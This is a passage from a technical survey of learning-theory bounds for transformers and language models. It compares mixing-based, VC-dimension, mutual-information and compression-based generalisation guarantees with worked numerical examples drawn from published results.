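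This bound is too weak to be useful for real language models. The probabilities of reaching the full contexts sum to one, so a is at most one divided by the number of full contexts. For GPT-3, this limit is about 10⁻⁹⁶²⁸, yet the illustration for large models sets a to 10⁻⁶. The chain may mix far faster than the bound suggests, but proving that would require a different argument.

The pre-training bound rests on a different assumption, about the data. It requires a Marton coupling for the sequence of training contexts, the device behind the concentration inequality of the mixing section. A matrix Γ records the dependence: its entry (i, j) is the largest probability that context j differs between two coupled copies when context i is changed. Zekri and colleagues also assume that every token's true probability is at least c₀ > 0. Let E be the expected total variation distance between the true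 and predicted next-token distributions at a fresh context, and Ê its average over the training contexts. With probability at least 1 − δ,

E ≤ Ê + A √(log(2/δ)/n), with A = 2‖Γ‖ √max{log V + 2U/τ, log(1/c₀)}.

Here U is an upper bound on the norm of the matrix that turns the last vector into logits, and τ is the temperature. The bound depends on N and T only through the total number of tokens n and through Γ. The theorem bounds the difference between out-of-sample and in-sample error. Nobody can compute Ê for text, because it compares the model with the true distribution.

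The factor A turns out to be largely unnecessary. Total variation distance lies between 0 and 1, so changing one context changes Ê by at most 1/n. The same concentration inequality then gives

E ≤ Ê + ‖Γ‖ √(log(2/δ)/(2n)),

which contains neither the architecture nor the floor c₀. Take V = 32,000, d = 4,096 and 2 × 10¹² tokens, roughly the values for Llama 2 7B, and use the authors' approximation U ≈ V√d. At 95% confidence and ‖Γ‖ = 1, their extra term is 0.0055, compared with 0.000001 for the simpler one.

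However, ‖Γ‖ = 1 is too optimistic. Neighbouring contexts overlap, so ‖Γ‖ is about ℓ even for independent tokens, and real text has longer dependence still. For independent tokens with ℓ = 4,096, the published term becomes 22.5, although the distance being bounded can't exceed 1, while the simpler term is 0.004.

The bound's weakest premise is that the model was chosen independently of the data. The concentration inequality applies to one fixed model, and A contains no term for the number of models that training could have selected. A model that gives the true probabilities at every training context and guesses uniformly elsewhere has Ê = 0 but a large error at fresh contexts, however small the right-hand side becomes. A bound for trained models also needs a term such as log|F|, which here would be much larger than log(2/δ).

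The reported correlation between the bound and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, is weak evidence for the bound. Zekri and colleagues computed an error for released Llama and Gemma models from their vocabulary size, width and number of training tokens, and found that models with larger computed errors had lower scores within each family. They did not estimate ‖Γ‖, so the computed error is essentially proportional to √(V√d/n). This error falls as n grows, but models trained on more tokens tend to score higher regardless of the theorem. The formula also gives a model of twice the width a 19% larger error when V and n stay the same, whereas larger models usually score better. The same paper includes a version of the bound for Markov chains in the prompt, where experimenters know the true probabilities and can measure the error directly.

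### Many sequences, each with fading dependence

Li et al. treat the training data as N independent sequences of length T. Each sequence may have its own distribution, but dependence within a sequence must fade quickly. They measure this dependence by φ(j), the most that knowing the past can change the probability of an event j or more steps ahead, and assume that φ(j) is at most a constant times exp(−φ₁jʳ) for some positive φ₁ and r. The loss must lie between 0 and a constant c, and the weight matrices must have bounded norms.

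The proof splits the transformer into the layers that produce a vector for each position and the final matrix that turns this vector into probabilities. The Rademacher complexity of the whole is at most a multiple of the layers' complexity plus the complexity of the final step for one fixed set of vectors. For the layers, the logarithm of the covering number is W times a logarithm of norms, depth and precision. Up to logarithms and architecture-dependent factors, the excess loss over the best model in the class is at most of order

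√(W/n) + √(dV/n) + c/√N + c(1 + 2Σⱼ φ(j))/√T + c × disc.

The last term accounts for differences between the sequences' distributions, and no amount of data reduces it. More documents reduce the first three terms but not the one with √T. If c = 10 nats, T = 512 and the tokens are independent, the √T term is 0.60 nats at 95% confidence, even with infinitely many documents. For the two-token chain that switches with probability 0.01, the factor in brackets is about 50, which raises the term to 30 nats.

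Much of this penalty comes from the method of proof. If each whole sequence counts as one example, the bound vanishes as N grows, requires no mixing condition and has no 1/√T term, but its capacity term is of order √(W/N) instead of √(W/n). Li et al. count every token in the capacity term, but they have to assume mixing and long sequences. Their assumption that dependence fades rapidly is also the least plausible one for text, where a name or topic can matter throughout a document.

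Their experiments do not settle whether the bound describes training. They trained nine small transformers, tested them on 512-token sequences, and reported perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss.

| Change from the base model | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| Base: 29 million weights, all data, training length 512 | 1.49 |
| Half of the data | 3.17 |
| 2 million weights | 5.76 |
| 310 million weights | 1.05 |
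| Training length 256 | 24,343 |
| Training length 64 | 316,024 |

More data and longer sequences both helped, as the bound suggests. But a perplexity of 316,024 corresponds to a loss of 12.7 nats per token, which is worse than a uniform guess over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The likely cause is that the model had never seen most of the positions in the test sequences, rather than an estimation error of order 1/√T. A perplexity of 1.05 corresponds to 0.05 nats per token, far below normal values for text, so the test data may be very repetitive or overlap with the training data. Larger models also had lower loss, although the bound on the excess loss grows with W. This is consistent with the bound because the best loss available in the class also changes with W.

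### One trajectory

Without independent sequences, the learner must rely on mixing along a single path. *Higher-Order Transformer Derivative Estimates for Explicit Pathwise Learning Guarantees* (Limmer, Kratsios and colleagues, 2024) studies this case, with N = 1 and n = T. The data are vectors Xₜ in a bounded region. They follow a Markov process, though several recent vectors may need to be combined into one state to make it Markov. The learner also sees Yₜ = f*(Xₜ), where f* is an unknown smooth function.

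The process must contract, meaning that each step multiplies the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of two copies started differently by at most a constant κ < 1. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. A log-Sobolev inequality, a condition on how quickly the process smooths out differences, is one way to guarantee contraction. For a first-order chain with every pair of tokens at distance one, κ is the largest total variation distance between two rows of the transition matrix. It is 0.2 in the opening example and 0.98 for the chain that switches with probability 0.01.

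For blocks of two tokens, the same distance fails. The blocks aa and ab lead to blocks that begin with different letters, so one step brings them no closer. A distance that gives more weight to recent tokens can fix this if the dependence is weak enough.

Under these conditions, the difference between the average training loss and the expected loss at any given future time is, for all transformers in the class at once, of order

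[log(1/δ) + (log n)^(1/s)]/√n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here s is the number of derivatives the proof uses, and it can be as large as one likes. Because the bound covers the whole class, it also applies to a trained model, unlike the fixed-model argument above.

The transformer's derivatives connect the rate to the architecture. A bound that used only the Lipschitz property would have to cover every Lipschitz function, and the error for such a large class falls very slowly when the input has many dimensions. A transformer with smooth activation functions can be differentiated many times, and Limmer and colleagues bound all of its derivatives in terms of the number of heads, the depth, the widths and the limits on the weights. These transformers therefore belong to a much smaller class of smooth functions, for which the 1/√n rate holds in any dimension. A larger s improves the logarithmic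 factor but may considerably increase the constant, which depends on the largest derivative of order s.

The assumption that Yₜ contains no noise fits language worst, because the next token in a text is random even when the context is known. The equation Yₜ = f*(Xₜ) would still hold if f*(Xₜ) and Yₜ were both the vector of true next-token probabilities, but the learner observes only the token that occurred, not those probabilities. The result is therefore about regression on dependent data and does not directly give a sample complexity for next-token prediction.

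### Documents with a shared and a private part

Kong and colleagues do bound the KL error of next-token prediction. They achieve this by assuming much more about the source, which they call the nonparametric two-factor model. In each document, the probability of token x after a given past is proportional to

exp[g(last k₁ tokens) · φ₁(x) + h(last k₂ tokens) · φ₂(x)].

The embeddings φ₁ and φ₂ represent tokens as vectors of d₁ and d₂ numbers, which the functions g and h take as inputs. The linguistic function g is the same in all documents, while the context function h is drawn anew for each document and never observed. After "ordered a", for instance, g could make nouns more likely, while h makes "beer" more likely in a story set in a bar. Each document therefore comes from its own Markov chain of order k = max(k₁, k₂).

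Both functions must be smooth, so that similar contexts have similar continuations. Between contexts at distance u, h changes by at most a constant times u^β₂, where the smoothness β₂ is at most 1. The smoothness β₁ of g may be larger, which means g has more derivatives. The learner minimises the log loss of the last token over N documents of length T.

The main theorem adds an estimation error to three approximation errors. The estimation error is the logarithm of the covering number divided by N, times the limit on the logits. The approximation errors come from representing g, from inferring h within one document, and from the fact that a finite vocabulary covers the embedding space unevenly. When the embeddings are spread almost evenly and the network's size is chosen well, the expected KL error is, up to logarithms,

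V/N + N^(−2β₁/(2β₁ + d₁k₁)) + T^(−2β₂/(2β₂ + (d₂ − 1)k₂)) + V^(−2β₂/(d₂ − 1)).

The first term is the error from learning the embeddings, and the second is from learning g. A feed-forward network of width m has about m² weights, which add about m²/N to the estimation error, and its error in representing g is m^(−4β₁/(d₁k₁)). Choosing m to make these two errors equal gives the rate in N. Depth and the number of heads need to grow only as powers of a logarithm.

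The third term shows how much a longer document helps in learning h. The last term doesn't fall with more data, but for V = 50,000 and k₂ = 2 it is smaller than the third for any document of realistic length.

The rates in N and T are slow unless the embeddings have few dimensions. With β₂ = 1, d₂ = 3 and k₂ = 1, the third term is T^(−1/2), or 0.01 at T = 10,000. With d₂ = 10 and k₂ = 2, it is T^(−0.1), or 0.40 at the same T, and halving it requires a document 1,024 times as long. Kong and colleagues point out that g is easier to learn if it combines simpler functions of a few variables, or if its inputs lie near a low-dimensional surface. They conjecture that a low-dimensional surface also makes h easier to learn.

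It may seem odd that document length helps at all, since training uses only one prediction per document. The weights don't store h, however. They store a procedure for estimating h from whatever document the model is reading, and attention performs this estimate as a local average:

1. The first attention layer uses the position vectors to copy the embeddings of the preceding tokens to each position. Every position then holds the context in which its token occurred.
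2. A feed-forward network computes g for this context. It divides φ₂ of the observed token by exp(g · φ₁), which compensates for tokens that are frequent only because g favours them.
3. The second attention layer compares the current context with every earlier one and averages the adjusted vectors, with more weight on similar contexts.
4. The last feed-forward network rescales the average to the known length of h, and the output matrix combines it with g to give the logits.

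The comparison uses an inner product. Let z be the current context vector and zₛ the one at an earlier position s, both of the same length. Then zₛ · z is a constant minus ‖zₛ − z‖²/2, and softmax applied to the scores zₛ · z/λ² gives weights proportional to

exp(−‖zₛ − z‖²/(2λ²)).

Statisticians call such a weighted average a Nadaraya–Watson estimator, and λ its bandwidth. With λ = 0.5, a context at squared distance 0.1 gets about 45 times the weight of one at squared distance 2. If λ is close to zero, only exact repetitions of the context get non-negligible weight, as in a count table. With a larger λ, the estimate uses more of the data but mixes in contexts with different continuations.

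This trade-off produces the rate in T. A fraction of about λ^(d₂ − 1) of the vocabulary lies within distance λ of a given token, so roughly Tλ^((d₂ − 1)k₂) earlier contexts are similar to the current one in all k₂ positions. The variance of the average is one divided by this number, the squared error from inexact matches is λ^(2β₂), and the best λ makes the two equal.

The argument shows that the class contains a transformer that predicts well in this way. Given enough documents, the model with the lowest training loss must then predict about equally well, though it may use a different method. The argument does not cover whether gradient descent finds such a model. It is also open whether training on all tokens of each document would make g faster to learn.

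The least realistic assumption is that g and h are bounded. Like the bounded logits in the previous section, this rules out confident predictions over a large vocabulary unless the bounds are loose, and the theorem doesn't specify how its constants grow as the bounds loosen. If the bounds stay fixed while V grows, every token's probability tends to zero. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that real next-token distributions put almost all probability on a few tokens, and they do not intend the model to generate text.

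### Independent sequences and the VC dimension

All of these results use limits on the size of the weights, logits or losses. Yang and colleagues instead allow arbitrary real weights and study transformers that return a single answer for an input of length T. These transformers replace softmax with hard attention, in which each position averages only the positions with the highest score. For transformers with depth L and W weights, Yang and colleagues prove that the VC dimension is at most of order LW log(TW), and that it reaches order LW log(TW/L) for some architectures.

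The upper bound comes from counting the label patterns that a transformer can produce on m inputs as its weights vary. As long as the ranking of the attention scores and the set of active feed-forward units stay the same, the output is a polynomial in the weights. Each layer adds a number of comparisons polynomial in m, T and W, and their outcomes divide the weight space into regions. Over L layers, the logarithm of the number of possible label patterns is at most of order LW log(mTW). Labelling the m inputs in every possible way requires 2ᵐ patterns, so m is at most of order LW log(TW).

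The lower bound uses the input as a lookup table. Each of its T positions stores a different pattern of about log₂ T labels, and the weights determine which position attention reads. Repeating the lookup in each layer gives the factor L, but only because a single weight can encode L different addresses in its digits. This takes 132 bits when L = 12 and T = 1,024, which is more than a 16-bit weight can hold. Counting the possible weight settings therefore again gives a better bound for networks stored at this precision. For the smallest GPT-2 model, that bound is 1.3 × 10⁹, compared with 3.6 × 10¹⁰ from the VC formula with its constant set to one.

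If some transformer in the class labels every input correctly, about LW log(TW)/ε independent sequences are enough for an error rate of ε, up to a factor of log(1/ε). The class can express more functions on longer inputs, so the number of sequences required grows with the length T, but only logarithmically. By contrast, in the bounds of Li et al. and Kong et al., longer sequences reduce the error.

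Training on more tokens from each sequence doesn't necessarily help either. Yang and colleagues also consider training on all T′ tokens that a deterministic transformer generates before its final answer. This requires on the order of LW log((T + T′)W)/ε sequences, and no learning method can improve on that by more than logarithmic factors in the worst case. However, *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) shows that when the weights have fixed precision and the total number of tokens is fixed, lengthening the sequences can sometimes be exponentially more efficient than adding new ones.

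The VC result is tight up to logarithmic factors, but it applies to hard-attention transformers judged on whether their answers are correct, not to softmax transformers that predict probabilities. For softmax attention, the best upper bound on the VC dimension that Yang and colleagues know of is polynomial in T. Kong and colleagues avoid this difficulty by bounding the weights and using covering numbers.

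### The results compared

The rates below omit logarithms and constants. In the row for Kong and colleagues, p and q are the exponents given above, which depend on smoothness and dimension.

| Result | Assumption about the data | Rate | Quantity bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zekri and colleagues | dependent contexts with a Marton coupling; every token has probability at least c₀ | A/√n, with A proportional to ‖Γ‖ | out-of-sample minus in-sample total variation error, for a fixed model |
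| Li et al. | N independent sequences, each with rapidly fading dependence | √(W/n) + √(dV/n) + 1/√N + 1/√T + a constant | excess log loss over the best model in the class |
| Limmer and colleagues | one bounded trajectory of a contracting process; smooth target without noise | 1/√n | generalisation gap, for all models in the class |
| Kong and colleagues | N independent documents with a shared function g and a private function h | V/N + N⁻ᵖ + T^(−q) + V^(−2β₂/(d₂ − 1)) | KL error for the last token of a fresh document |
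| Yang and colleagues | N independent sequences, labelled by a transformer in the class | LW log(TW)/N | share of wrong answers |

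## Bounds based on information and compression

The capacity bounds of the previous section depend on every model that an architecture can express, including those that training would never produce. If training ended at the same weights whatever the data were, the network could not overfit, however many weights it had. More generally, weights that retain little about the training data cannot fit much of the chance variation in them. The mutual information I between the data and the trained weights measures how much they retain:

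I = E[KL(P(data | weights) ‖ P(data))].

It is zero if the weights are independent of the data, and at most log|F| if training picks one of |F| models.

### From mutual information to the generalisation gap

Kavian and colleagues use this quantity to bound the expected generalisation gap for N independent sequences of length T from a Markov chain. The chain need not belong to the model class, but all logits must lie between −B and B.

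For weights w, let g(w) be the expected loss on fresh data minus the average training loss. If someone fixed w before seeing the data, g(w) would be zero on average. Trained weights depend on the data, and an inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan limits the difference this can make. For any λ > 0,

λ E[g(w)] ≤ I + E log E′[exp(λ g(w))],

where E′ averages over new training sets that played no part in choosing w. The second term therefore concerns a fixed model, and concentration inequalities apply to it.

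The next step is to bound how far one token can move the training loss. Changing a token alters its own loss term by at most 2B + log V. The up to ℓ later terms that it affects change by at most 4B each, because the logit and the logarithm of the softmax denominator can each change by 2B. With K = 2B(1 + 2ℓ) + log V, the average loss over NT tokens changes by at most K/(NT). Paulin's version of McDiarmid's inequality, from the section on mixing, then gives

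log E′[exp(λ g(w))] ≤ λ²τK²/(8NT).

Dividing by λ leaves I/λ + λτK²/(8NT), which is smallest at λ = √(8NT·I/(τK²)). The result is

E[gap] ≤ (2B(1 + 2ℓ) + log V) √(τI/(2NT)).

Here τ is the smallest value of τ(δ)((2 − δ)/(1 − δ))² over all δ between 0 and 1, where τ(δ) is the number of steps after which any two starting tokens lead to distributions within δ of each other in total variation. The squared factor is at least 4, so τ is at least 4, with equality when the tokens are independent.

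Kavian and colleagues state the bound for chains of order up to ℓ, but the concentration inequality in the proof requires a first-order chain, and for higher orders the bound can fail. One example is the two interleaved copies of a two-token chain from the opening section, with each copy switching tokens with probability 10⁻⁹. Neighbouring tokens are independent, so τ = 4. In a sequence of a million tokens, all odd positions almost always hold the same token, and so do all even positions. If the learner gives the first token of the training sequence a logit of 10 and the other token a logit of −10 in every context, then I = log 2, and for ℓ = 2 the bound is 0.12 nats. The training loss is 0 if the two copies agree and 10 if they differ, so it averages 5, while the expected loss on a fresh sequence is 10. The actual gap is therefore 5 nats.

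### How little the weights may retain

For B = 10, ℓ = 128, V = 8,000, NT = 10⁸ and τ = 4 (its minimum value), K is 5,149 and the bound is 0.73√I nats. This is below log V, which is 9.0 nats, only if I is under about 150 nats, meaning the weights retain at most about 27 bytes of information about the 100 million tokens.

Most of this comes from the factor 1 + 2ℓ. Kavian and colleagues remove it by treating the last ℓ tokens as one state, as in the block construction of the opening section. Each loss term is then a function of consecutive states, and its range is only 2B + log V. The refined bound is

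E[gap] ≤ (2B + log V) √(τ′I/(2NT)),

where τ′ is the same quantity as τ but for the chain of blocks. This form is also valid for data of order up to ℓ. In the interleaved example, τ′ is far larger than the number of tokens, so the bound correctly gives no useful guarantee.

However, a block's newest token stays in the block for another ℓ − 1 steps, so two blocks that differ in that token remain different until step ℓ. Hence τ′ is at least 4ℓ, even for independent tokens. In the example, τ′ is at least 512, the bound is at least 0.046√I nats, and the limit on I rises to about 38,000 nats, or just under 7 kilobytes. The penalty for a longer window now grows like √ℓ instead of ℓ.

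For short documents, a simpler argument gives a smaller bound. If each sequence counts as one example, its average loss lies in a range of length 2B + log V, and the same derivation gives the bound (2B + log V)√(I/(2N)) without any condition on mixing. This bound is smaller than the refined one whenever T < τ′, which always holds when T < 4ℓ. If the 10⁸ tokens form 500,000 stories of 200 tokens each, the limit on I becomes 96,000 nats.

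Nobody knows how much a trained network retains in this sense, because I depends on how the weights would vary over all possible training sets. A network with 25 million 16-bit weights could retain up to 2.8 × 10⁸ nats. At that value the refined bound is 772 nats, and bringing it below log V would take 7 × 10¹¹ tokens. The bound therefore explains good generalisation only if the weights retain a tiny fraction of what they could.

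### Deterministic training

Mutual information is least useful when training is deterministic. If every data set leads to different weights, the weights identify the data completely. *On the Generalization Gap of Streaming Federated Learning with Markovian Data* (Kavian, Sefidgaran and colleagues, 2026) points out that mutual information can then be infinite. With a finite vocabulary, it cannot exceed the entropy of the training set, but that entropy grows in proportion to NT and cancels the NT in the denominator. At one nat of entropy per token, the refined bound in the example is at least 464 nats for any amount of data.

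Rate-distortion theory, which studies how far one can compress something while tolerating a given error, offers a way out. Replace the trained weights by a compressed version whose expected gap is lower by at most ε. Let R(ε) be the smallest mutual information between the data and any such version. Applying the first bound to the compressed weights and adding ε gives

E[gap] ≤ (2B(1 + 2ℓ) + log V) √(τR(ε)/(2NT)) + ε.

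The compressed weights only have to exist. Nobody needs to find them or use them for prediction.

A one-parameter model shows how rounding can tighten the bound. Suppose that 10,000 independent tokens are a or b with equal probability, and a model without context learns the share of a. The mutual information between the learned share and the data is 5.3 nats, and for B = 1 the bound is 0.088 nats. Rounded to two decimals, the share is 0.49, 0.50 or 0.51 in 99.7% of training sets, so the information falls to 0.9 nats and the bound to 0.035 nats. Rounding changes the expected gap by less than 0.0001 nats. The bound is still 350 times the actual gap, because the gap is about 1/n, or 0.0001 nats, while the bound falls like 1/√n.

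### Margins

To find an explicit value for R(ε), Kavian and colleagues use margins instead of log loss. The margin at a token is the logarithm of the ratio of its predicted probability to that of its strongest competitor. For some θ > 0, they compare the share of fresh tokens with a margin below −θ/2 to the share of training tokens with a margin below θ/2, so the training data have to meet a stricter standard.

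The proof compresses the weights by projecting each row of a weight matrix onto a random space of much lower dimension. It drops rows with a small norm and adds noise to the others, which limits how much information they carry. Random projections nearly preserve inner products, so the margins rarely change by more than θ/2. Up to constants, the resulting bounds are

- C²ℓ³/θ² × √(τ log(V·NT)/(NT)) for the linear-logit model, and
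- C⁴ℓ²/θ² × √(τ log(ℓV·NT)/(NT)) for a single self-attention layer,

where C limits the norms of the weight matrices. Replacing τ by τ′ removes one factor of ℓ from each. The power of ℓ is lower for attention because the layer averages over the context instead of adding up ℓ contributions. On the other hand, the attention bound grows with the fourth power of C.

With C, θ and the unknown constants set to one, and the other values as before, the bounds are as follows.

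| Model | With τ = 4 | With τ′ = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear logits | 2,200 | 190 |
| Self-attention | 19 | 1.6 |

All four values are vacuous, because the difference between two shares cannot exceed 1. Setting C to 1 is also optimistic, because C may grow with the vocabulary size V, which otherwise appears only inside a logarithm. If each token has a single possible successor, a linear model needs a norm of about θ√V to predict every successor with margin θ, so C²/θ² is about V, or 8,000. The margin also matters less for text than for ordinary classification, since even a perfect predictor often ranks another token above the one that occurs.

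The work on federated learning extends these bounds to several devices that each train on their own data stream and periodically average their weights. The new bounds contain the same powers of ℓ and become weaker as the devices average more often, although frequent averaging may speed up training.

### What happens when the context grows

In the TinyStories experiment from the opening section, longer windows lowered both training and test loss but widened the gap between them. Kavian and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with about 25 million weights from scratch for each window of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 tokens. Each run took 10,000 gradient steps with 64 windows per step. They used a vocabulary of 8,000 and held out a tenth of the tokens for testing.

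Part of the wider gap may come from additional training rather than longer context. Every position in a window served as a target, so the runs with ℓ = 128 trained on 82 million targets and those with ℓ = 2 on 1.3 million.

A second experiment avoids the problem by using one target per window. Kavian and colleagues took hourly oil temperatures of an electricity transformer from the ETTh2 dataset and divided them into 20 levels. For each window length, they trained a two-layer attention model for 15,000 updates, with five random seeds. They randomly assigned blocks of the series to training or testing and left buffers between them so that windows did not overlap.

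| Window | Test loss, in nats | Gap, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.82 | about 0.07 |
| 32 hours | 0.73 (lowest) | between the two |
| 128 hours | slightly above 0.73 | about 0.17 |

The training loss fell substantially as the window grew, and the gap increased overall, though not at every step. With I and τ fixed and B = 10, the first bound would grow by a factor of 50 between windows of 2 and 128, and the factor √ℓ in the refined bound would grow eightfold. The measured gap grew by a factor of about 2.4. This does not contradict the bounds, because they are only upper limits and I may change with the window. The experiment supports the predicted direction of the effect but not its predicted size, which Kavian and colleagues did not set out to test.

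They also asked why the test loss stopped improving. In a separate analysis, they trained a transformer to predict all seven variables of the series from between 1 and 168 hours of history, and tested it on data later than its training data. The loss was lowest at 24 hours, and a statistical test that allowed for dependence between neighbouring hours found no improvement from longer histories. A daily cycle would explain this well, but a trained network may also fail to use available information. The result therefore gives the useful memory of this model and training method, which may be shorter than that of the series. The minimum is also shallow. The loss at 34 hours was only 0.012 nats higher, and the two searches that included 24 hours differed by 0.005 nats at that setting.

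### Replacing information by file size

Description length is easier to measure than mutual information. Suppose we choose a code for models before seeing the data, with no codeword beginning another, and let D be the length in nats of a model's codeword. The terms e^(−D) then sum to at most one, so if each model's guarantee fails with probability at most δe^(−D), the probability that at least one guarantee fails is at most δ. A model that compresses to a small file therefore gets a stronger guarantee, even if its architecture could express many complicated models.

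Lotfi and colleagues combined this idea with Azuma's inequality, a concentration result for sums whose terms have mean zero given the past. At each token, the difference between the expected and the actual loss is such a term, whatever the earlier tokens were. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the code therefore satisfies

average expected loss at the training contexts ≤ training loss + Δ √((D + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

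The bound requires no mixing condition, for the same reason as the in-sample argument for finite classes. Lotfi and colleagues keep Δ, the range of the loss, finite by averaging each prediction with the uniform distribution, which gets a small weight α. This makes Δ equal to log(1 + (1 − α)V/α). They train an extra output of the network to choose α for each context.

Their 2024 results were the first non-vacuous bounds for language models used in practice. They stored the LLaMA2 models at 2 bits per weight and compressed the files further with gzip. The table converts their values from bits to nats.

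| Model | Weights | Tokens used for the bound | Bound | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 9 billion | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 9 billion | 5.9 | 10.8 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 9 billion | 7.3 | 10.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3.0 | 10.4 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 13 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3.1 | 10.4 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 70 billion | 1.2 trillion | 4.4 | 10.4 |

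Larger models have worse bounds here, although they fit the data better. At 2 bits per weight, the description of LLaMA2-70B is about 9.7 × 10¹⁰ nats, so the square root is 0.20, compared with 0.064 for the 7-billion-parameter model. This difference, multiplied by a loss range of more than 10 nats, outweighs the larger model's lower training loss.

Counting tokens rather than documents as examples also made milder compression worthwhile. For a network the size of GPT-2 small, the extreme compression used in the earlier document-level bounds gives a bound of 7.3 nats, while a milder method that builds each weight matrix from block-diagonal factors gives 5.3 nats.

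### Transformers against count tables

A bound of 5.3 nats might reflect only simple statistics such as word frequencies. To check, Lotfi and colleagues computed the same bound for (k+1)-gram models, storing only the nonzero counts. They compared the results with bounds for versions of GPT-2 small whose context was limited to the last k tokens.

| Context length | Count table, in nats | Transformer, in nats |
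|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 15.5 | 5.5 |
| 1,024 | – | 5.3 |

For contexts of up to one token, the table is the more compact description. With two tokens its bound is barely better than a uniform guess, and with four it is vacuous, because the number of counts to store grows quickly. The transformer's bound keeps falling because the model uses the same weights for all contexts.

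Lotfi and colleagues see this as a sign that transformers capture long-range correlations, but extending the context from 4 to 1,024 tokens improves the bound by only 0.2 nats. Most of the transformers' advantage over count tables therefore comes from describing short-range dependence compactly.

In another experiment, GPT-2 models were trained on number sequences and their weights were then stored at lower and lower precision. The models lost accuracy on random sequences much sooner than on sequences generated by short formulas. Compression therefore removes memorised detail before regular patterns, which these bounds require if a compressed model is to predict well.

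### Using the variance of the loss

Azuma's inequality allows for the full range of the loss at every token, although most losses vary far less. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, replace it with an inequality of the kind David Freedman introduced, which takes the variance into account. Let Lₜ be the loss at token t, L̄ₜ its expected value given the context, and Yₜ a guess at the loss made before the token appears. Finzi and colleagues use the loss the model would expect if its own prediction were correct. The proof considers

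exp(s(L̄ₜ − Lₜ) − v(s(Yₜ − Lₜ))), where v(x) = x − log(1 + x),

for a number s small enough that s(Lₜ − Yₜ) stays below one. Substituting v turns this into e^μ(1 + s(Yₜ − Lₜ)), with μ = s(L̄ₜ − Yₜ). Given the past, its mean is e^μ(1 − μ), which is at most one. The product over all tokens therefore exceeds e^D/δ with probability at most δe^(−D), and taking logarithms gives, for all models at once,

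average of (L̄ₜ − Lₜ) ≤ (D + log(1/δ))/(sn) + average of v(s(Yₜ − Lₜ))/s.

For small x, v(x) is about x²/2, so the last term is small if the losses stay close to the guesses. This allows a large s, which makes the main term proportional to D/n instead of √(D/n).

Let r be the number of nats of model description per training token. For W weights stored at b bits each, r is (W/n)·b·log 2 plus a negligible term. After smoothing, the bound becomes

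expected loss at the training contexts ≤ training loss + r log V + σ√r + √(2r) + quantisation gap.

The quantity σ measures how much the losses vary, √(2r) accounts for the effect of smoothing, and the quantisation gap is the increase in training loss from storing the weights at b bits. The left side refers to the smoothed and quantised model, but the right side uses the training loss of the original model.

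Suppose that V = 50,000, b = 3, and there are 20 training tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Then r is 0.104. With σ = 0.3 and a quantisation gap of 0.1, the four terms are 1.13, 0.10, 0.46 and 0.10 nats. Their total, about 1.8 nats, agrees with Finzi and colleagues' estimate. For a training loss of 2 nats, the bound is 3.8 nats, far below the 10.8 nats of a uniform guess. With the same r, the main term in Azuma's inequality would be at least 2.5 nats.

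Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights and public training data and checkpoints. They chose checkpoints trained on about 20 tokens per weight and quantised the weights to 4 bits. Quantisation failed on the 12-billion-weight model, so they left it out. For the other models, the bound improved with size.

Because r does not change at a fixed ratio, the improvement can come only from a lower training loss, a smaller quantisation gap and a smaller σ. The fitted curve for σ is 0.27 + 8,337·W^(−0.54), which reduces σ√r from 0.28 nats at 70 million weights to 0.12 at 7 billion. The terms r log V and √(2r) together remain at 2.0 nats for every size, so the guaranteed gap shrinks with scale by only a fraction of a nat.

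More data per weight would help much more. With 7 billion weights, 2 trillion tokens and V = 32,000, storing each weight in 4 bits gives r = 0.0097. The terms r log V and √(2r) are then 0.10 and 0.14 nats. If σ and the quantisation gap stay at 0.3 and 0.1, the total guaranteed gap is under 0.4 nats.

### Does information grow as fast as the network?

Counting bits per weight may overstate how much a large network has learned. Finzi and colleagues estimate the amount from the training curve. Imagine a sender who transmits the training data one token at a time, encoding each with the model as trained so far. The receiver updates an identical model after every token, and so ends up with both the data and the trained weights. The cost beyond encoding the data with the final model is

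Σₜ [loss of the current model on token t − loss of the final model on token t].

This resembles the redundancy in the section on minimax rates, but with the final model in place of the true source. If the loss approaches its limit like n^(−β), the sum grows like n^(1−β), more slowly than the number of tokens. For Pythia, the estimate grew roughly like the square root of the number of weights. It was larger than 4 bits per weight at the measured sizes, and by extrapolation would fall below that only at 20 to 30 billion weights.

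This is evidence about information growth, but not a guarantee. A rigorous upper bound on the information in the weights would require subtracting a lower bound on the code length of the data given the model. The final model's loss gives only an upper bound on that length, since a better code may exist. The argument also assumes the shape of the training curve without explaining it.

### Training contexts and fresh contexts

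Finzi and colleagues, like Lotfi and colleagues, bound the loss only at the training contexts. These are the right contexts for some applications. In antibody design, an example from Lotfi and colleagues, biologists start from known sequences and use a model to choose which changes to make. For a model with 94 million weights trained on antibody sequences, the bound on the loss is 1.1 nats, compared with a loss of 3.4 nats for a uniform guess.

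Such a bound does not extend to fresh contexts merely because the model is compressible. Suppose again that a two-token chain switches with probability 0.001 and the training sequence consists entirely of a. A model that always gives a probability 0.999 has a very short description and is nearly optimal at every training context, but its loss on a fresh sequence of b's is 6.9 nats per token. Finzi and colleagues find it intuitive that good performance at the training contexts should carry over to whole sequences, but leave the question open. The assumption is much more plausible with millions of independent documents than with one long sequence.

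The bound of Kavian and colleagues covers fresh sequences, and a short description of the model also limits the mutual information in that bound. A 7-billion-weight model stored at 2 bits per weight can retain at most 9.7 × 10⁹ nats. With 1.2 trillion tokens, ℓ = 4,096 and B = 10, the refined bound on the gap is at least 247 nats, whereas Lotfi and colleagues bound the whole expected loss at the training contexts by 3.0. Nearly all of the difference comes from the factor √(4ℓ) = 128, which accounts for overlapping contexts. Without it, the bound on the gap would be 1.9 nats.

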